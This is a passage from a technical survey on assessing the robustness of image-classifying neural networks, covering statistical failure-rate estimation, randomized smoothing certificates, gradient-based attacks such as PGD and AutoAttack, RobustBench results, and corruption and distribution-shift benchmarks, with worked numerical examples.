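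$$(2x_2 - 0.1) + 2(0.1 - x_2) = 0.1 \le 0,$$

which is false. If $x_1 \le x_2$, the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$, and

$$(x_1 + x_2 - 0.1) + 2(0.6 - x_1) + (x_1 - x_2) = 1.1 \le 0,$$

which is also false. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole region, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums are right. It can do this with exact fractions. How the verifier found the multipliers no longer matters, so neither its bugs nor its rounding can lead the checker to accept a false proof.

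Such proofs can be very long. VNN-COMP does not yet require them, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. A checker of this kind would still accept the network with the two large terms, because the network's margin is positive in real-number arithmetic.

Closing that gap requires verifying the program that will run. The tool takes the network's compiled code, or source code with fixed compiler settings, and models each operation in its actual order with its exact rounding rule. It would detect that $x + 2^{24}$ rounds to $2^{24}$ and report a counterexample. But because every addition and multiplication includes a rounding step, the tool can no longer treat a layer as a linear function, which makes large networks much harder to verify. The proof also applies only to that version of the code on processors that follow the same rules, so engineers who change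 the library or the chip have to check again.

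## Statistical evidence: estimating how often a network fails

Sampling avoids many of the difficulties that verifiers face. The assessor draws changed inputs at random, runs the network on each one and counts the errors. This works for networks of any size and design, without access to their parameters. If the tests run the deployed program on the deployed chip, the results also reflect rounding errors there. But the result is weaker than a proof, because it only gives an upper bound on how often the network fails, and there is some chance that the bound is wrong.

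### The probability of failure around one input

Let $D$ be a probability distribution over the perturbation region $P(x_0)$, for instance one that makes every input in the region equally likely. The failure probability at $x_0$ is

$$p(x_0) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \notin R(x_0)\big).$$

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the output stays acceptable, $1 - p(x_0)$. A requirement for it sets a limit on $p(x_0)$, such as 0.1 per cent. Worst-case robustness concerns whether the region contains an adversarial example, while probabilistic robustness concerns the proportion of random perturbations that produce one (Zhao, 2025, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*). A proof that the region contains no adversarial example holds for every choice of $D$, but an estimate of $p(x_0)$ holds only for the $D$ that the assessor used.

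Verification and random testing can give different answers for the two-input network from the section on verifiers, whose critical epsilon is 0.45. At a perturbation size of 0.46, the second input ranges from 0.04 to 0.96, and the network errs wherever it is 0.05 or less. A verifier finds a counterexample and reports that the network is not robust. The failing inputs form a strip 0.01 wide in a square 0.92 wide, so about 1.1 per cent of uniformly drawn inputs fail. An assessor who tests 100 of them has about a one in three chance of missing every failure, since $(1 - 0.0109)^{100} \approx 0.33$. The assessor needs 275 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

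Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) make the same comparison with margins in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*. Their deterministic robustness level is the smallest margin in the region. Their probabilistic level is the highest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with a stated probability, so it is never below the deterministic level. In the example, the smallest margin is $-0.02$, but 95 per cent of the inputs have a margin of at least 0.072.

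### The average over the domain

A system in use meets many nominal inputs. Its overall failure rate is the average of $p(x_0)$ over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\big[p(x_0)\big].$$

This average does not show how the failures are distributed. An average of 0.1 per cent can mean that every image fails under one perturbation in a thousand, or that one image in a thousand fails under every perturbation. A car that photographs a traffic light several times, with fresh noise each time, will probably correct the first kind of error by taking the majority answer, but with the second kind it will get the same wrong answer every time. Zhao therefore also lists measures that focus on the worst cases, such as conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over only the worst few per cent of cases.

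The two cases also need different tests. Suppose an assessor takes 100 images and tests 1,000 perturbed versions of each. That makes 100,000 runs, but if one image in a thousand is bad, there is a 90 per cent chance that the 100 images include none of the bad ones. Testing more perturbations of each image does not change that chance. To support a claim about the domain, the assessor needs many nominal inputs, drawn in the proportions in which the system will encounter them.

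### How many passing tests are enough

Suppose the assessor draws $n$ inputs independently and the network passes on all of them. If its failure probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $p_{\max}$, the assessor needs

$$(1 - p_{\max})^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p_{\max})} \approx \frac{3}{p_{\max}}.$$

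| Failure probability below | Passing tests for 95% confidence | Passing tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| one in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion | about 6.9 billion |

The confidence describes the test, not the particular network. A network that fails 0.1 per cent of the time or more has at most a one in twenty chance of passing all 2,995 runs. If a team tests twenty versions that each fail exactly 0.1 per cent of the time, it can expect about one to pass. The calculation is also invalid if engineers correct the network after a failure and then rerun the same inputs, because the inputs are no longer independent of the network.

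Networks with error rates below the permitted rate often fail such a test. A network that errs on average once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one error in 2,995 runs. If the assessor decides in advance to allow one error, the test needs about 4,740 runs.

Three billion runs may be feasible when a computer generates the perturbations, since they take 35 days at 1,000 images a second. But nobody can collect three billion independent photographs of traffic lights. Successive frames from one drive show almost the same scene, so a million frames may amount to far fewer independent tests.

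### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Bounds from a verifier can limit the failure probability even when they are too loose to prove robustness. For the two-input network at 0.46, the triangle relaxation gives

$$m \ge 0.228\,x_1 + 1.772\,x_2 - 0.424.$$

The right-hand side is zero or negative on 7.7 per cent of the square, so at most 7.7 per cent of uniformly drawn inputs can fail. The true failure rate is 1.1 per cent, but the 7.7 per cent limit is certain and needs no samples. Zhao describes PROVEN, a method for larger networks that combines such linear bounds with a probability inequality.

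Importance sampling concentrates tests where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a verifier has proved that the two-input network is right wherever $x_2$ exceeds 0.14. The remaining strip makes up 10.9 per cent of the square. If a tenth of the samples inside it fail, the estimated failure probability over the whole square is $0.109 \times 0.1$, or 1.1 per cent. At that failure rate, a hundred samples from the strip would include no failures only about once in 38,000 attempts. *Robustness of Neural Networks* proposes combining a verifier with sampling in this way but reports no experiments.

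Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid importance sampling because it works poorly for networks with many inputs. They use multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for estimating particle transmission. As *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains, the method writes the probability of a rare event as a product of larger ones. For a margin $m$ and falling levels $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_{K-1} > 0$, the product is

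$$\Pr(m \le 0) = \Pr(m \le L_1) \times \Pr(m \le L_2 \mid m \le L_1) \times \dots \times \Pr(m \le 0 \mid m \le L_{K-1}).$$

Webb and colleagues start with 10,000 random inputs and keep the 10% with the lowest margins. The highest margin among these becomes the first level. They copy the remaining inputs until they have 10,000 again, then move each copy in 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the region where the margin is below the level. They then keep the lowest 10% again, set a new level, and repeat the process until the level reaches zero.

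In the two-input example, the lowest tenth are the inputs with $x_2$ below 0.132. In that strip, 10.9 per cent of the fresh inputs fail, so the estimate is again $0.1 \times 0.109$, or 1.1 per cent. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the method needs about nine rounds and fewer than 100 million runs. Plain sampling needs three billion runs to produce three failures on average.

The estimate is unbiased only if the scores vary continuously and the random steps spread the copies perfectly at every level, which in practice they don't. Because the copies move towards low margins, they may never reach a small pocket of failures surrounded by inputs with high margins. If no failure exists, the level may never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, which doesn't prove that there are no failures. Cohen, Rosenfeld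 and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against multilevel splitting because it appeared to lack the formal high-probability guarantees that plain sampling has.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification shows that the network can violate 172 of them and always satisfies the other 328. Plain sampling and splitting both estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328. Ten billion plain samples found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in 3 seconds rather than 3 minutes.

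They also applied splitting to a network of about two million parameters that classifies small photographs into 100 classes, and the estimates agreed with those from plain sampling. In another experiment, they trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data. A yes-or-no answer at 0.1 would not have shown this. The minimum in that experiment was about $10^{-109}$. Plain sampling cannot check estimates this small, so the evidence that splitting is accurate comes from much more common failures.

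### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a worst-case guarantee if the system changes how it makes decisions. Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier $g$ from any base classifier $f$. To classify an input $x$, they make many copies of it, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and run $f$ on the results. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often.

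Suppose $f$ gives the leading class on a proportion $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and the runner-up on a proportion $p_B$. An attacker who moves $x$ by some distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the distance is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the votes cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Of all base classifiers with a given $p_A$, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. A move of length $r$ lowers its share of votes from $p_A$ to

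$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this. The runner-up can gain votes in the same way. The leading class is certain to stay ahead for any move shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two terms are 2.326 and $-2.326$, so $R = 0.25 \times 4.652 = 1.16$. No input change with an $L_2$ norm below 1.16 can alter $g$'s answer. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about $f$.

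The true $p_A$ is unknown, so the certificate uses an estimate. Cohen and colleagues run $f$ on 100 noisy copies to identify the leading class, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often $f$ returns that class. From this count they calculate a lower confidence limit, which they use in place of $p_A$. They take $p_B$ to be $1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate. The chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1 per cent. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 1.15 if 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, but only 0.67 if 99 of 100 agree.

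As Zhao points out, this method does not measure probabilistic robustness, although it uses random perturbations. It makes a worst-case claim about $g$, and randomness affects that claim only through the estimate of $p_A$.

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs with a standard 50-layer network as the base classifier. The table gives the best noise level for each radius.

| $L_2$ radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
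|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to work on photographs of this size. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still finds that smoothing scales to larger models and datasets than verification does.

A certificate for $g$ does not apply to $f$, so engineers have to deploy $g$ and run the network many times for each decision. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, $g$ gave no answer 12 per cent of the time with 100 runs, which took 0.15 seconds per prediction, and 1 per cent of the time with 10,000 runs. An attacker can also cause a missing answer by altering an image to bring the vote close to a tie, so the system needs a safe response when $g$ gives none. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends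 the method to regression, rules it out where the output has to match that of the original network, as in physics simulations.

The base classifier usually needs training on noisy images, because otherwise its predictions under noise vary too much to give a useful certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that this training lowers accuracy on unaltered images and prevents engineers from certifying an existing network without retraining it.

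Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1 per cent rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more runs. But when the network classifies every noisy copy the same way, cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of runs needed for the same radius. Verifiers can also certify false claims, because of bugs and rounding, and their results include no estimate of how often this happens.

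Computing time is a more serious problem. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 of them at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares and calibrating the predictions once on a separate set of images. Guarantees from such calibration usually hold on average over inputs like those in the calibration set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls these guarantees marginal, and calls guarantees that hold for each certified input pointwise. Under a marginal guarantee, the false certificates may all be for one unusual kind of image.

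Smoothing also works much better for $L_2$ regions than for $L_\infty$ regions. An $L_2$ ball of radius $R$ around an image with $d$ values contains an $L_\infty$ ball of radius only $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a photograph of 150,528 values, the radius of 1.16 shrinks to 0.003, about three quarters of one of the 255 brightness steps. To certify 8 brightness steps at the same $p_A$, $\sigma$ would have to be about 5.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would hide almost all of the picture.

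Using another kind of noise does not avoid this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that guarantees robustness over an $L_\infty$ ball for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for nearly all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice for this purpose among distributions that apply the same noise independently to each pixel. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier might still do better.

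### Rotation, blur and other structured changes

Smoothing gives useful certificates only for changes that are small in pixel distance, and tilting the camera changes pixels by far more. *PRoA* estimates the failure probability for such changes directly. For each image, the assessor calculates $d$, half the gap between the two highest class probabilities, then applies the change with random settings, such as random angles. A trial passes if every class probability moves by less than $d$. A pass guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, because the highest probability falls by less than $d$ and every other probability rises by less than $d$. Some larger movements also leave the class unchanged, so this test can overstate the failure probability.

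Let $\hat\mu$ be the share of passes after $n$ draws. The method certifies the image if $\hat\mu - e(n) \ge 0.95$, rejects it if $\hat\mu + e(n) < 0.95$, and otherwise draws more samples. The allowance for error is

$$e(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of a wrong verdict. An assessor who checks after every batch and stops at the first favourable result gives luck many opportunities, so the usual limits for a fixed number of tests do not apply. This formula remains valid however often the assessor looks.

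It is also loose. At $\delta = 0.0001$, an image that passes every test needs about 3,830 draws for a certificate, whereas the zero-failure calculation, which fixes the number of tests in advance, needs 180. For a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, the two methods would need about 10 million and 9,206 draws respectively.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 test images. The table shows results at 99.99 per cent confidence for a network with ordinary training.

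| Change | Right at a random setting | Certified to fail less than 5% of the time | Right at every setting in a grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 26.9% |
| Shift up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 62.8% |
| Brightness and contrast up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 72.6% |
| Blur | 18.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The three columns estimate different things, and their values differ widely for rotation. The network classifies about three quarters of randomly rotated images correctly, but it is reliable over the whole range of angles for only a third of the images. Adversarial training against small $L_2$ changes raised the certified share for blur to 18.8 per cent but lowered the share for rotation to 15.4 per cent.

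For 57.8 per cent of 500 ImageNet photographs, the method certified that a network of 26 million parameters fails on at most 5 per cent of rotations up to 30 degrees. (When explaining this figure, *PRoA* describes these as the images that fail more than 5 per cent of the time, which reverses its own definition.) The method also handled a vision transformer of 87 million parameters, taking 34 to 71 seconds per image. Verifiers struggle with transformers a thousandth of that size, though they try to prove a much stronger property.

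*PRoA* describes a tolerance of 5 per cent as widely accepted in practice. That is very high for a safety-critical camera, because at 30 images a second it permits an average of 1.5 errors every second.

### Measuring error under sensor noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a robustness measure that covers a whole data set. They add normally distributed noise to each numerical input, in proportion to how much that input varies in the data, and calculate the network's mean squared error. They repeat this many times with fresh noise and take the 95th percentile of the errors. The method treats the network as a black box, and a related error score extends it to classifiers.

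They tested five data sets and raised the noise from 0 to 1 standard deviation in steps of 0.01. They fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth, to each resulting curve. They then used the fitted curves to build an index between 0 and 1, where a higher value is supposed to mean more robustness. The table lists this index beside the noise level at which the error limit reaches twice the noise-free error.

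| Data set | Robustness index | Noise that doubles the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths in the United States, by year | 0.99 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates in 31 countries | 0.66 | 0.073 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.303 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 0.28 | above 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.17 | 0.153 |

The two columns give nearly opposite rankings. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the errors. On the fitted curves, the error limit levels off at 242 times the noise-free error for cancer deaths but only 2.2 times for heart disease. An engineer who needs to know how much noise a network can withstand should therefore use the doubling points rather than the index.

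The evidence for the first two data sets is also weak. Each has 31 points, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on the same points they used to train them. The cancer network's only input is the calendar year. The noise that doubles its error limit shifts the year by about six months, and death rates change over time, so part of the measured error may be correct behaviour. Averaging the error is a further weakness for a safety case, because one dangerous mistake among 1,000 images hardly changes the mean squared error.

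### Whether rare failures are tolerable

Supporters of probabilistic robustness point out that engineers accept small risks in other systems. *PRoA* cites an ISO safety guide under which some risk remains after every protective measure, and compares a network with a wireless link that occasionally loses a message. *Robustness of Neural Networks* argues that the inputs near a nominal one are not equally likely, so an error on a very unlikely one may be acceptable in practice. Zhao thinks worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in benign environments.

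These arguments hold only if the test distribution resembles the real one. Under uniform perturbations of size 0.46, the two-input network fails 1.1 per cent of the time. If the second input instead follows a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls in the failing strip only 1.3 times in a million. If a faulty sensor always reads 0.46 too low, the network fails every time.

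Part of the claim can still hold if the mismatch is limited. If no input is more than $K$ times as likely in operation as in the test, the failure probability in operation is at most $K$ times that in the test. With $K = 10$, 2,995 passing tests still support a failure probability below 1 per cent. But $K$ grows quickly with the number of input variables. If each of 100 independent variables can take some values 10 per cent more often than the test assumed, $K$ can reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and the tests no longer give a useful bound. *Robustness of Neural Networks* suggests using a standard distribution where the real one is unknown. This may help to compare two networks, but it does not give the failure rate in operation.

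The acceptable error rate also depends on how often the system acts. At 30 images a second, an error probability of one in a million per image means an average of one error about every nine hours. Such errors may be harmless if the system waits until several images give the same result and the same error does not persist across them.

The distribution of inputs is irrelevant when an adversary chooses them. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that their method may miss counterexamples in a very improbable part of the region. In networks with many inputs, random and deliberate changes can have very different effects. Suppose the margin is a linear function of 10,000 pixels with equal weights. If each pixel changes by an independent, uniformly random amount, the effects mostly cancel out. An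 attacker who changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 173 times the standard deviation of the random effect.

If the margin at the nominal image equals ten of those standard deviations, random noise causes an error with a probability below $10^{-22}$, but the attacker can cause one with less than 6 per cent of the permitted change to each pixel. No feasible number of random tests would reveal this weakness, so an assessor who expects an adversary has to search for failures deliberately.

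## Experiments that search for failures

An attack is a program that searches for errors. It starts at or near a nominal input and keeps changing the input until the network errs or the program reaches its step limit. Assessors attack their own networks even when they expect no adversary, because a good attack finds errors much faster than random sampling.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast a quantity changes as each input value increases. The best-known one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

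$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{P}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, which is large when the scores favour a wrong class, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel, so each pixel moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$, or stays unchanged if its gradient is zero. The projection $\Pi_P$ moves any point outside the region to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ ball, this limits each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its nominal value.

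The two-input network from the section on verifiers shows how this works. Suppose each input may move by up to 0.46 from $(1, 0.5)$, and the attack lowers the margin directly, in steps of 0.2. At the nominal input the margin is $2x_2 - 0.1$, so its gradient is $(0, 2)$. The attack leaves $x_1$ unchanged and lowers $x_2$ to 0.3 and then 0.1, and the margin falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.1. The next step would take $x_2$ to $-0.1$, so the projection moves it back to 0.04, where the margin is $-0.02$. The attack finds a counterexample in three steps, whereas random testing needed 275 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

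*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) contrasts PGD with an older attack that takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. That step can overshoot or miss if the gradient changes direction on the way, so PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training with ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

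### Why a failed attack proves little

If the inputs may move by only 0.4, the same attack stops at $x_2 = 0.1$ with a margin of 0.1 and finds no counterexample. In this network, 0.1 is the smallest margin in the region, but the attack does not show this. In larger networks, an attack can miss a counterexample, as SuperSimple's attack did on SoundnessBench, so assessors restart the attack from several random points.

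An attack gives only the upper bound $U$ on the smallest margin. The share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that share. The 2,995 passing runs in the previous section support a claim about the failure rate because the assessor drew the inputs at random. An attack's inputs are not drawn at random, so a failed attack provides no confidence level for such a claim.

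Attacks fail on some networks because of gradient masking, in which the gradient gives no useful direction although counterexamples remain. Suppose an engineer tries to protect the two-input network by rounding each input to the nearest 0.02. Tiny changes to an input now usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point, even though the counterexample at $x_2 = 0.04$ still exists.

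Large scores can have the same effect. If the engineer multiplies both scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the margin at the nominal input becomes 900. The usual loss is then $\ln(1 + e^{-900})$, and a computer using 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this loss and its gradient to zero. An attack on this loss fails even though the network is as fragile as before.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

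AutoAttack reduces the risk of such mistakes by running four attacks with fixed settings, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- A targeted Auto-PGD, which aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss divides the margin by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has no effect.
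- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces another class.
- Square, which alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The same paper shows why testing with one attack is not enough. It reports tests of a face classifier with MID, a defence meant to protect the privacy of training data, on 1,024 images at a radius of 0.031. The classifier's accuracy was 88.8 per cent against Square alone, 0.9 per cent against each version of Auto-PGD, and zero against all four attacks together.

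*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations in a large study. Several published defences on the leaderboard classify 89 to 94 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly but less than 2 per cent under AutoAttack.

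A fixed set of attacks can still miss errors that an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, would find. An adaptive attack on the rounding defence would keep the rounding when running the network but ignore it when calculating the gradient. PGD then finds the counterexample in three steps again.

MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values, appeared to raise the accuracy under attack of the leaderboard's best network from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An adaptive attack that replaced the operator's gradient with an approximation cut this to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the network's accuracy without the operator. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still describes the MeanSparse network as the most robust because he ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

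Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when researchers also tested it on counterexamples they had found for the network it was built from. RobustBench restricts entries with random steps or internal optimisation loops, because such defences often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

Some of this checking can be automated. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a test that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. Because the test covered so few cases, the reported confidence interval for its detection rate is wide, from 64 to 100 per cent.

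### The best result on CIFAR-10

The most common setting on RobustBench is CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255. In April 2026 the best known robust accuracy in this setting was 73.71 per cent, achieved by the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. That network classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The PGD-trained network from 2017 scores 44.04 per cent under AutoAttack.

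In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues claimed 74.97 per cent in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but the leaderboard did not list their network. They obtained the figure from their own run of AutoAttack, and the MeanSparse case shows how much an adaptive attack can lower such a figure.

Making networks more robust also makes them less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared RobustBench's networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. At this setting, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. More than half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure was available for the same one, but the exact matches alone gave a slightly larger gap of 7.9 points.

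A score of 100 per cent may be impossible, because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. It got 632 wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and for 39 per cent of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

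If the people would also have been right on every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46 per cent. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 per cent. Three colleagues are a small sample, and as members of the research team they may not see the images as outsiders would. Still, the study gives an estimate of how often a common radius includes inputs outside the functional set. In Bartoldson and colleagues' projections, accuracy also levels off near 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching this level by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

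### Common corruptions

Most cameras face rain and blur more often than deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues distinguish robustness to attacks from robustness to corruption, meaning unintended changes to data. Assessors usually test robustness to corruption with a benchmark, a fixed set of altered images for comparing networks.

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), is the model for most of these benchmarks. It applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

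Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. If $E_{s,k}$ is the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $k$, the corruption error is

$$CE_k = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,k}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,k}},$$

and the overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions. A lower score is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on unaltered photographs but scored 76.7 per cent on ImageNet-C, so it had lost part of its advantage. Like any average, the score can hide a failure in one condition, such as fog.

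RobustBench reports plain accuracy on corrupted versions of the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs. The two best entries, from 2021 and 2022, both reach 92.78 per cent, about four points below their accuracy on unaltered images.

A network can also score well on a robustness test because it saw similar distortions in training. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues argue that huge collections of web images already contain blur and compression, so the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer unfamiliar to networks trained on them. They designed six new distortions that are unlikely to occur in such collections. These were hard for current networks, although the best networks matched or outperformed the best human participants.

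Driving benchmarks also include faults caused by vehicle motion and sensors. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong and colleagues applied 27 corruptions to three driving datasets and tested 24 detectors. The corruptions included bad weather, motion and misaligned sensors, and affected cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Motion corruptions did the most damage. Detectors that used only cameras were especially fragile, while those that combined cameras with lidar held up better, a difference that a benchmark of single photographs could not have shown.

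### Whether artificial tests predict natural shifts

Simulated fog is useful evidence only if networks that handle it also handle real fog. More generally, engineers want to know whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network receives in operation and those used to train and test it.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, with 204 ImageNet networks and 213 test conditions. The natural shifts included newly collected photographs, video frames and household objects in unusual positions. More accurate networks tend to do better on any new set, so raw accuracy there says little about robustness. Taori and colleagues instead measured effective robustness,

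$$\rho = a_{\text{new}} - \beta(a_{\text{old}}),$$

where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are a network's accuracies on the original and new images, and $\beta$ is the new accuracy that is typical of ordinary networks with the same $a_{\text{old}}$. For example, if networks with 76 per cent on the original images usually get 64 per cent on the new ones, a network that gets 67 per cent has an effective robustness of 3 points.

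In these experiments, robustness to artificial shifts carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Networks trained to withstand noise or adversarial examples mostly stayed close to the trend for ordinarily trained networks. Training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, but not all.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They found that larger networks and artificially altered training images could improve results on some real shifts, but that no method helped on every shift they tested. The two studies are compatible if transfer depends on how closely the artificial change resembles the real one. The experiments in *PRoA* are consistent with this explanation, since adversarial training helped with blur but made the network worse at handling rotation.

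*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) looked more closely at the effect of training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues filtered a large web collection of images into two training sets, one with only natural photographs and one with only renditions, such as drawings. They trained image classifiers on each set and tested them on the missing style. Much of the apparent robustness of networks trained on the full collection came from training images in the same style as the test images. An engineer who relies on a large pretrained network should therefore check whether its training data included the conditions of the intended domain, though suppliers may not disclose this.

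### Testing many regions at once

An attack usually stops at the first error it finds around an image, so it does not show which kinds of error are common. Downing and Bultan's *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (2025) describes MuL2, a tool that samples around many images at once. MuL2 is a black-box method, meaning it runs the network without access to its parameters.

MuL2 starts with a set of correctly classified images and a radius $r$. It draws random points on the surface of the $L_2$ ball around each image, moves any impossible pixel value to the nearest valid one, and runs the network. Sampling only the surface instead of the whole ball makes little difference, because in a space of 784 pixels almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. How impossible pixel values are handled matters much more. For two classifiers of digits, discarding invalid images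 instead of correcting them wasted over 98 per cent of the samples.

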